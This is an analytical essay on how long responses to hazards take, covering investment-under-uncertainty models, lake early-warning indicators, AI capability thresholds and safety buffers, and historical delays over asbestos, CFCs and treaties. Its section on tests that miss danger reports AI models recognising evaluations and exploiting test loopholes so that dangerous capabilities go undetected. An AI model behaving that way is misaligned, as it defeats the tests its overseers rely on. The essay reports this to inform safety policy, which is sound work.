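If a factory takes six years to build, a firm that waits for demand to rise before starting will miss the first six years of high demand. A firm that starts earlier will have a factory, or most of one, when demand rises, and it can abandon the project if demand collapses. Greater uncertainty makes the best outcomes better, but the option to abandon limits how bad the worst can get. *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) points out that this option strengthens the incentive to start.

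The mechanism also applies to preventing harm if people can start a response and then cancel it. In the example above, no response takes less than two years, so officials who start today can still stop after 18 months if the danger turns out not to be real. If the harm is 100, starting now is better than waiting 18 months as long as they have lost less than 1.56 of the 10 by then. Drafting a law or designing a vaccine factory might meet that condition, but a ban that closes an industry on its first day probably wouldn't.

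The effect of uncertainty on investment depends on the length of the lag. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the Bar-Ilan and Strange model and found that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, more uncertainty hastens investment over some range, and the range widens as the lag grows. An earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, describes the profit level that triggers investment as first rising and then falling with uncertainty, which would mean that the hastening occurs when uncertainty is high. So a long response time doesn't always reverse the case for waiting. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* presents a related model in which uncertainty doesn't affect the best plan if the lag is long enough and the discount rate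 is zero.

### Uncertain completion times

Bar-Ilan and Strange assumed that the firm knows how long construction will take, but often it doesn't. Jeon and Nishihara give the example of Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor. Construction began in 2005 and was expected to finish in 2009, but it took until 2022.

In Jeon and Nishihara's model, uncertainty about construction time always makes firms invest sooner than they would with a fixed construction time of the same average length, because future revenue is discounted. At a net discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of revenue that starts in exactly 5 years is worth 61 cents today. If it is equally likely to start after 1 year or 9 years, it is worth 66 cents on average, because finishing four years early adds more value than finishing four years late removes. The uncertain project is worth as much as one that takes exactly 4.2 years.

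Whether this result applies to preventing harm depends on how the danger behaves:

- **A danger that can strike at any time.** With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance of finishing before the harm is e^(−0.1R), the same function as the discount factor. It is 61% for a fixed five-year response and 66% for the uncertain one, so Jeon and Nishihara's result carries over.
- **A danger with a deadline.** If the window closes after 6 years, the fixed response is always on time, but the uncertain one is late half the time. If it closes after 4 years, the fixed response is always late, and uncertainty helps.
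- **A danger that doubles.** If harm doubles every year, it grows 32-fold over a fixed five-year response and 257-fold on average over the uncertain one. Uncertainty makes the response much worse, but it is still a reason to start early, since each year of waiting doubles the larger number.

An analyst who applies the result without checking whether the problem has a deadline could therefore see an unpredictable response as an advantage when it is the main cause of failure.

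Another difference is whether waiting provides information. A firm can learn about demand for its product without building anything, but, as Crouzet and Eberly point out, a drug company has to run trials to learn whether a drug works. They show that greater uncertainty can increase investment when only investing reveals what a project is worth. For dangerous technologies, the equivalent investment might be a testing programme. If officials postpone the tests along with the precaution, they may learn nothing by waiting.

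### Inertia in climate policy

In many problems, no single date separates a timely response from a late one, and a late start just makes the response more expensive. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, built this into a model of climate policy. In their model, the annual cost of cutting emissions is proportional to

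x² + D²A²,

where x is the fraction of emissions cut, A is the change in x from one year to the next, and D is the time, in years, that the energy system takes to change. Doubling the speed of the transition quadruples the second term. Most models at the time implied a D of about 20 years, roughly the life of cars and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues argued that 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because buildings, cities and transport networks last longer and depend on one another.

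They then estimated the cost of delaying emissions cuts by 23 years, from 1997 to 2020. At a 3% discount rate, the delay raised the total cost of keeping carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million by 25% with a D of 20 years and by 70% with a D of 50 years. With a ceiling of 550, the increases were 3% and 10%. A slow system therefore made delay very expensive only when the ceiling was also low.

In 1997 nobody knew which ceiling would prove necessary. With a D of 50 years, the best policy cut emissions by 7% in 2020 if the ceiling was certain to be 550. If it was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650, and people would learn which in 2020, the best cut doubled to 14%. The average ceiling was the same, but switching late to the strictest target cost more than having cut too much for the loosest. If people wouldn't learn the ceiling until 2035, the best cut in 2020 rose to 21%, so a longer wait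 for the information called for more action before it arrived.

That last result is strong evidence against assuming that uncertainty favours delay, but it arises partly because the model requires the world to stay under the ceiling whatever the cost, without comparing that cost with the damage from exceeding it. A model that let a government abandon the 450 target as too expensive would show a weaker case for early cuts. Inertia affected the cost of delay much more than it affected the size of the best early cut. Under the uncertain ceiling, raising D from 20 to 50 years raised the best cut only from 12% to 14%.

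### Learning about AI while adopting it

In economic models of AI adoption, "waiting" usually means delaying the technology, so deploying AI corresponds to digging the canal and delay is the precaution.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. In the paper's illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves output growth by 0.6 percentage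 points a year, and almost 60 if it improves growth by 1.8 points.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. When the damage is small compared with the output, faster growth can favour faster adoption instead. The exact durations deserve little weight, since they chose the parameters for illustration and say that the true values are very uncertain.

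Their model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), the chance of discovering a harm instead rises with adoption. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3 in each. Without learning, full adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If full adoption reveals after one period whether AI is harmful, and society can then withdraw it, the cutoff rises to 50%. When adoption is irreversible, a planner inclined to adopt should hold back, and a sceptical one may gain from a limited trial. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for direct effects and may miss what happens once many people change their behaviour in response to AI.

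In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes, and that nobody can scale it back. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer may scale the technology by each date. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. Among the rules they consider, this one gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or how far the developer's interests differ from the public's. In an extension, people can also develop safeguards over time, but this becomes harder as the technology grows. Scaling more slowly then gives them more time to respond as well as more information.

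Extra time is useful only if someone uses it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes this point about AI safety research, though nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of that research removes. The paper finds that safety research may become more productive if a developer waits for better models to help with it, but the earlier models then run without the protection that research could have provided. If one of them exceeds an agreed limit on risk, a later pause can't undo that.

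The three adoption models also leave out most of the response time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector that can switch back does so as soon as a disaster occurs. In Gans's model, withdrawal is complete by the start of the second period. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the regulator can adjust the cap as soon as evidence arrives.

Adding a withdrawal delay to Gans's model lowers the chance of harm below which full adoption is worthwhile. With the benefit still at 1 and the damage at 3, this cutoff falls from 50% to 40% if withdrawing a harmful technology takes half of the second period. If withdrawal takes the whole period, the cutoff falls to 33%, the same as if society had learned nothing, because the technology can't be withdrawn in time to prevent any of the second-period damage. A regulator who hopes to learn from deployment therefore needs to estimate the withdrawal time before deployment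 begins.

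## Whether a warning comes early enough to act on

Waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning's *lead time*, the time from when it appears until the window closes, is longer than the response time.

The Collingridge dilemma is a general reason to doubt that a warning will come early enough to act on. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that by the time people know enough about a technology's effects to see what needs changing, changing it has become slow and expensive.

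Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response would take 2 years when a product is launched and 6 months longer for each year the product has been in use. The response must be finished within 10 years of launch. If the evidence arrives 6 years after launch, the response takes 5 years and finishes a year late. If it arrives 5 years after launch, the response takes 4.5 years and finishes six months early. Getting the evidence one year sooner means the response finishes a year and a half sooner.

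Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, so there may still be a period when the evidence is good enough to act on and change is quick enough to help. Ecologists have looked for such a period in models of lakes.

### One lake, two causes of collapse

In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) asked whether warnings of ecological collapse come early enough for managers to prevent it. They modelled a fishery like those in the lakes of northern Wisconsin, where large predatory fish eat smaller fish, and the smaller fish eat the predators' young. While predators are plentiful, they keep the small fish scarce enough for their own young to survive. If predators become rare, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predators may not recover. Ecologists call such a large, abrupt and lasting change a *regime shift*.

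In the model, either fishing or building houses on the shore can cause the shift. Anglers remove the predators directly, while building reduces the supply of trees that fall into the shallows, where young fish hide. An authority can cut fishing quickly, but restoring the habitat takes much longer. The trees have to grow first, as Carpenter explains in Devitt (2009), *Study*.

The latest safe date to start acting depends heavily on what causes the shift. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), a modelled lake could be 10 years into a shift caused by angling and a cut in the catch would still prevent permanent change. For the same kind of collapse caused by shoreline building in the same model, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started, a difference of 55 years.

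Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Measurements such as fish numbers then swing more widely (higher variance), and each one is more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation). These changes can serve as warnings, but Biggs and colleagues found that they rise sharply only once a shift has begun. If angling is causing the shift, there can still be time to act, provided managers do so at once, but if shoreline building is causing it, the warning comes more than 45 years too late.

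The exact numbers depend on the model's settings and shouldn't be applied to real lakes. A safer conclusion is that the faster people can change the cause, the later a warning can arrive and still be useful. Biggs and colleagues recommended that researchers look for critical levels at which managers should act, instead of trying to detect a rise in the indicators. *Turning back from the brink* (2010), a research summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, also advises against trial-and-error policies that wait for evidence of harm.

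Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, studied a different model, in which phosphorus pollution turns a clear lake into one overloaded with nutrients. The phosphorus came from either a factory pipe or farm fertiliser. In both cases, they let the lake shift and then cut new pollution to zero. The lake recovered fairly quickly from the factory pollution but much more slowly from the farm pollution, because the soil kept releasing phosphorus long after farmers stopped adding it. The effect lag was therefore much longer for farm pollution, even though the cut was fully implemented at the same moment in both cases.

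Even managers who could act quickly and forcefully needed at least 20 years' warning from an indicator to keep the probability of a shift below 5%. The warning time they needed grew exponentially as action became slower. Assuming that each extra year of delay requires only one extra year of warning can therefore be too optimistic when pollution accumulates during the delay.

### How often the indicators are wrong

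An early indicator is useful only if it can distinguish a system close to collapse from a stable one. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) tests this with three sets of data. For each set, the researchers fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse, then used each model to generate 500 artificial records. They compared rising variance with a more demanding method that calculates which of the two models fits a record better. The table shows how many approaching collapses each method caught when it raised false alarms on 5% of the stable records.

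| Source of the data | Measurements | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice-core record of a past glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas, the variance alarm was as likely to go off for a stable system as for one approaching collapse, so it provided no information. The better method needed no extra measurements, but it needed a suitable model of how the collapse would happen. The test also favoured the indicators, because the artificial records matched their assumptions. Some real collapses give no such warning, for example when a sudden shock causes them or the underlying cause changes too fast for a trend to appear. A fast-moving technology could have the same problem.

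Detecting early warnings is even harder in real lakes. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of indicator on plankton records from nine lakes. Most did no better than chance. The best general method, which combined several records and added new data step by step, classified 59% of monthly cases and 71% of yearly cases correctly, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

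A machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching shifts in the monthly data, but it also raised false alarms on 80% of the records with no shift ahead. About 15% of the records in the study were approaching a shift, so an alarm from the model would raise the probability of a shift only to about 17%. When the researchers scaled the data differently, the false alarm rate fell to 23%, but the model detected only 12% of the shifts.

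The indicators performed poorly partly because many abrupt changes in the lakes didn't seem to involve the kind of tipping point they can detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest measuring a system's stability more directly. The indicators may still be useful where people understand the mechanism, but these results give little reason to expect a general-purpose alarm for dangers nobody has modelled.

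### Thresholds and buffers in AI development

AI developers can look for danger more directly by testing whether a model can do dangerous things. Many publish safety frameworks built around *capability thresholds*, which are descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

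The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It has another for AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

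A test shows what a model can do on the day of the test. A developer who tests at intervals therefore needs a *safety buffer*: the alarm has to sound at a lower level of capability than the dangerous one. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. It then keeps improving until the next test, and perhaps until the new safeguards are ready. If development continues at the same pace throughout, the buffer must be at least

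B = g^(T + R),

where g is the factor by which the models grow in a year, T is the test interval and R is the response time, both in years. If the developer stops scaling up as soon as the alarm sounds, R drops out and the buffer only has to be g^T.

Anthropic's policy includes an example that illustrates g. If computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, "effective" computation grows 9-fold. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective computation would grow 81-fold. Anthropic also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It can test more often than it publishes, but three and six months are reasonable intervals to try in the formula. The last column uses a made-up response time of six months.

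| Growth in a year | Test interval | Buffer if development stops at the alarm | Buffer if development continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3 months | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 3 | 9 |
| 81-fold | 3 months | 3 | 27 |
| 81-fold | 6 months | 9 | 81 |

A buffer of 9 means the alarm must sound when a model has one-ninth of the effective computation at which it would become dangerous. If effective computation grows 9-fold a year, that buffer lasts a year, just long enough for a six-month interval between evaluations and a six-month response. If it grows 81-fold a year, the buffer lasts only six months, so the safeguards could arrive six months late. Anthropic treats such an acceleration as a danger in itself, and it would also shorten the warning of every other danger.

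In the table, whether development stops at the alarm matters more than how often the developer tests. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised publicly that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

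If competitors are close behind, the larger buffers are the ones that apply. They also apply for society as a whole unless every leading developer stops, because a pause at one company doesn't slow development at another.

The formula simplifies by treating danger as a smooth function of effective computation. Developers also improve models after their initial training, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an estimate of g that omits those gains will be too low. A useful ability may also appear suddenly, and then even an accurate g would give too small a buffer.

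### Which evidence should start which policy

A warning can come from a model's capabilities or from the effects it has already had on the world. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that different policies should respond to different evidence.

Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond mainly to demonstrated capability. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it yet. Governments therefore need to test models before release, which requires access to the models and staff who can assess them. The policies should also assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, they argue, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building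 a testing programme too early. They add that a capability shown in a test may not help attackers much in practice, so officials should consider real-world obstacles too.

Governments can reasonably base labour policy on observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages, if the disruption takes years, because they then have time to adjust. But Sarma and colleagues warn that job losses could be sudden and widespread if AI rapidly automates many kinds of office work. They also point out that retraining programmes and benefit systems take years of legislation and administration to build. So a government that waits for job losses before making payments still has to build the payment system earlier.

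A government with a working benefit system can respond quickly to a late warning, but one without such a system needs the warning years earlier. So the type of policy is only a rough guide to which evidence a government can safely wait for before starting it.

Sarma and colleagues are cautious about "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They recommend triggers for reassessment instead, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. This avoids committing a government to a response that may no longer fit the circumstances. But the government still needs the full time-to-decision after the trigger, so a trigger for reassessment has to come earlier than a trigger for action.

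### Tests that miss the danger

The buffer calculation assumes that every test detects a dangerous model. Suppose each test has a 50% chance of missing it and the misses are independent. It would then take five tests to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%. With a test every six months, the fifth could come two and a half years after the model passed the warning level. At 9-fold annual growth, the buffer for the testing period alone rises from 3 to 243.

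In practice, the misses may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI has since found more signs that its GPT-6.2 Astra model detected when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If a model hides an ability whenever it recognises a test, repeating similar tests may never reveal it, and a larger buffer wouldn't help. Developers would need a different kind of test, or evidence from real use.

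Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can also stop working as indicators within months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best models remained well below expert level. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% on it by September. A government that needed a year to respond to a rising score would not have finished before the score neared its maximum.

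People can disagree about what even a clear result means. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgement on its risk reports. Its threshold for AI research depends partly on why progress has accelerated, which people could dispute for months. At 9-fold growth a year, a three-month dispute multiplies the required buffer by 1.7. Agreeing beforehand on the tests and on who decides would remove some of that delay.

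Revisions to developers' safety policies add to the uncertainty. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. At least some of the changes were small, and Anthropic describes those of early April as clarifications. Developers have good reason to revise a badly chosen threshold, but the more freely they can change thresholds under commercial pressure, the less outsiders can rely on those thresholds to trigger a response.

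### The cost of false alarms

Setting an alarm to sound earlier usually makes it wrong more often. In the simulated population in the table above, rising variance caught 25% of collapses and raised false alarms in 5% of stable systems. At those rates, if 100 of 2,000 lakes were heading for collapse, the alarm would catch 25 of them and miss 75. It would also sound falsely for 95 stable lakes, so only 21% of the alarms would be real.

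An alarm that is wrong about four times out of five can still be worth acting on. If the precaution always works, acting is worthwhile on average whenever it costs less than 21% of the harm it would prevent. But this calculation treats each alarm separately. Past alarms about technologies have sometimes been false, and officials who have taken several unnecessary precautions may be slower to believe the next warning. That would lengthen the response time that alarms are meant to allow for.

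False alarms about AI could do harm that is difficult to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, restrict defensive uses of AI and discourage an unknowable amount of research. They also warn that the threat of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

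Developers can also exaggerate what a model can do. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one Meta released. An official who relied on the ranking could have overestimated the released model.

A large safety buffer, like a sensitive alarm, can prompt a developer to act too early or unnecessarily. Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs six months to respond and wants protection even if growth accelerates to 81-fold a year. The buffer must then be 81-fold. If growth stays at 9-fold a year, models will pass the warning level two years before they become dangerous, and the safeguards will be ready at least a year early. The developer pays for that extra year of safeguards even if progress stalls and the danger never arrives.

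A faster response would allow a smaller buffer. If the developer could respond in one month instead of six, the buffer would fall from 81-fold to 13-fold. At 9-fold growth per year, models would then pass the warning level about 14 months before the danger level instead of 24. The developer could wait for stronger evidence and still have time to respond if progress accelerated.

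## How long governments have taken to act on technological hazards

Governments, like AI developers, need less warning if they can respond quickly. For many older technologies, the dates of the response are on record. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts on 14 hazards when the first credible warning appeared and what regulators then did. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, effective action in many of the cases came years or decades after the first credible warning, and in some more than a century after. A second volume (2013) added leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and other hazards.

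The table divides five of these histories into stages. Each row follows one country or one treaty, because the dates differ widely from place to place.

| Hazard | First credible warning | First binding decision | Measure in force | Harm falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931 | 1932, but barely enforced | about 2020, on a 1999 forecast of deaths |
| CFCs and the ozone layer (worldwide) | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | 1994, measured as chlorine in the lower atmosphere |
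| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925 | 1973 | 1974 for unleaded pumps, later for limits on lead | late 1970s, measured in people's blood |
| PCBs (US) | 1937 | 1976 | 1979 | mid-1970s, measured in Great Lakes fish |
| BSE (Britain) | 1986 | 1988 | 1988 | 1993, measured in cattle |

PCBs are industrial fluids that manufacturers used in electrical equipment. Their levels fell before the ban because Monsanto, the American producer, had restricted sales in the early 1970s. BSE, or "mad cow disease", spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals, and the 1988 measure banned such feed for cattle.

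In these five cases, the first binding decision came 2, 13, 33, 39 and 48 years after the warning. The measure then came into force within three years, so most of the delay came before the decision. This pattern depends partly on counting the first measure even when it was very weak, as the British asbestos rules of 1931 were.

### Asbestos

Large-scale mining of asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The next year Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his factory workroom. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody checked the claim. In 1906 Murray told a government inquiry that factories were taking more care over dust than before, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos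 as a cause of industrial disease.

Factory officials considered the question again in the 1910s and twice found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, however, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

After a 1924 inquest into the death of Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker, and further medical reports, the British government commissioned the first health study of the asbestos workforce. The study, published in 1930, covered 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66% of those with at least 20 years' service. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had already quit through ill health. The government issued dust regulations in 1931, having taken 32 years to recognise the hazard and about one more to decide to act.

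The regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect the people who installed asbestos insulation, whose work was riskier. Inspectors brought two prosecutions in 37 years. Meanwhile, researchers linked asbestos to worse diseases. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 a team in South Africa tied asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause it. Britain set a new dust limit in 1969 without taking either cancer into account. It adopted a complete ban in 1998, which took effect the following year.

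Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay in regulating asbestos on a "latency lacuna". Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. By the time a study could measure the harm from one level of dust, factories had become cleaner, and their owners could answer that the results described conditions that no longer existed. Finding out whether the new conditions were safe would take another 20 to 40 years, during which factories would change again. A regulator who insisted on evidence about current exposure would have waited indefinitely. The same can happen with any technology that changes faster than its harms appear.

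The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, soon after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have prevented about 34,000 of those cases, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay.

### CFCs

Manufacturers used gases called CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In December 1973 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light, and they published the theory in June 1974, according to a Royal Society of Chemistry timeline. They then took it to policymakers and journalists because they thought nothing would happen otherwise, according to a first-hand account in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. They called for a ban on CFC spray cans and warned that losing 10% of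 the ozone layer could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans within about four years. The exact figure depends on which stage of the ban is counted. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* dates the ban to 1977, when US agencies announced their plan. A timeline from the University at Albany dates it to March 1978, when they issued the final rule, and the Royal Society of Chemistry to October 1978, when they stopped most manufacture.

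Canada, Norway and Sweden followed, but other countries and other uses kept the industry going, and the market was growing again in the 1980s. In October 1982 the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi measured unusually low ozone over Antarctica. British scientists reported in May 1985 that a hole in the ozone layer was opening there every spring.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer two months before the British paper reported the hole. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, it empowered the UN Environment Programme to start negotiating a treaty that would. Diplomats therefore already had a mandate and a place to meet when the news of the hole arrived. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the paper.

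A spokesman for DuPont, a leading CFC producer, said in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis", according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*. DuPont changed its position in March 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. The first version required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. After new data showed worse damage than scientists had expected, governments agreed in 1992 to end production in developed countries by 1996, according to EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation*.

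The European Environment Agency found that the total amount of potentially ozone-destroying chlorine in the lower atmosphere had been falling since 1994. Most of the early fall came from methyl chloroform, a solvent that breaks down in a few years. CFCs last for decades, and the ozone layer may not recover until 2060 or later. Governments acted too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, but they did prevent much greater damage, including, by IISD's account, about two million cases of skin cancer a year.

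### Why one response was faster

Ozone loss was easier to detect than asbestos disease because instruments could measure it every spring, whereas an asbestos worker might fall ill decades after leaving the factory. Andersen and Clubb write in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that policymakers often respond to a warning only after someone has estimated the cost of doing nothing. Molina and Rowland could offer such an estimate for ozone loss in 1974. In 1898, Deane had described the death statistics that would prove harm from dusty work, but for three decades nobody collected them for asbestos.

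The two industries also differed. A handful of chemical companies made most CFCs, and spray cans could work with other propellants. Asbestos was used in more than a hundred products within 20 years of the first mining. It also had substitutes, such as the mineral wool that many American oil refineries used in the 1940s and 1950s. But Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos cartels worked to keep substitutes from spreading, and asbestos stayed cheap because its price left out most of the cost of the disease it caused. That disease mainly harmed workers and their families, whereas ozone loss threatened everyone.

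In the preface to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency's executive director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, suggested that a lack of political will had mattered even more than the availability of trusted information. His judgement is plausible, but two cases that differ in at least four ways aren't enough to establish which difference mattered most.

The contrast between the asbestos and ozone responses depends on the starting point. Britain regulated asbestos about a year after the 1930 study, while governments took more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol. The asbestos response was slower overall because the decisive evidence took much longer to arrive and the first rules did little.

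### A two-year response by scientists

The response to recombinant DNA was faster than either. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that this might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made such safeguards a condition of its grants.

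The scientists who recognised the danger were doing the research themselves, so they could begin the pause as soon as they agreed to it. NIH could enforce its rules without new legislation because it funded much of the research. There was no established industry to object, and a short pause required little sacrifice.

The case is weaker evidence about how fast a government can restrain companies, because the NIH rules did not bind privately funded laboratories. The response was also never severely tested, since the feared organisms did not appear and NIH began relaxing the rules within three years.

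### How long rules and treaties usually take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined all 58 significant workplace health and safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it reported that they took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. GAO attributed the delays to growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the high standard of proof that courts require. An earlier GAO study, *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), found that 16 rules from several agencies took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14.

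OSHA can issue emergency standards much faster, but the courts can block them. It issued one for asbestos in 1983, and an appeals court struck it down the next year.

The seven-year average probably underestimates how long a newly proposed standard will take, because it covers only the standards that OSHA finished. Accounting for unfinished ones requires statistical methods beyond a simple average. One of the missing cases was silica dust, which scars the lungs much as asbestos does. A federal research institute recommended a stricter limit in 1974, and OSHA adopted it in 2016.

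Treaties need time to come into force even after governments have agreed on the text:

| Treaty | Text agreed or opened for signature | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants | May 2001 | May 2004 | 3 years |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1988 | 3 years 6 months |
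| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | not in force | over 30 years so far |

Part of this delay depends on the conditions negotiators set for a treaty's entry into force. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries on a named list, so any one of them can block it indefinitely.

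Agreeing on a text can take even longer. Negotiators wrote the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not yet decided whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

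The time-to-decision for autonomous weapons is still running after 13 years because governments have agreed to begin drafting but have not made a binding choice about what to do. If the experts finish on schedule in November 2028 and governments immediately adopt a binding treaty, it would come into force in early 2030 at the Montreal Protocol's pace of ratification, or in early 2033 at the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

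### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* says that the agency chose hazards that people had once treated as harmless and that later proved harmful, and that most of the experts had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, helped discover the ozone hole. Such authors know the details, but they may also be inclined to think that others should have listened sooner. A hazard that regulators dealt with promptly and quietly would be unlikely to make the list. The cases therefore show that long delays happen and how, but not how common they are.

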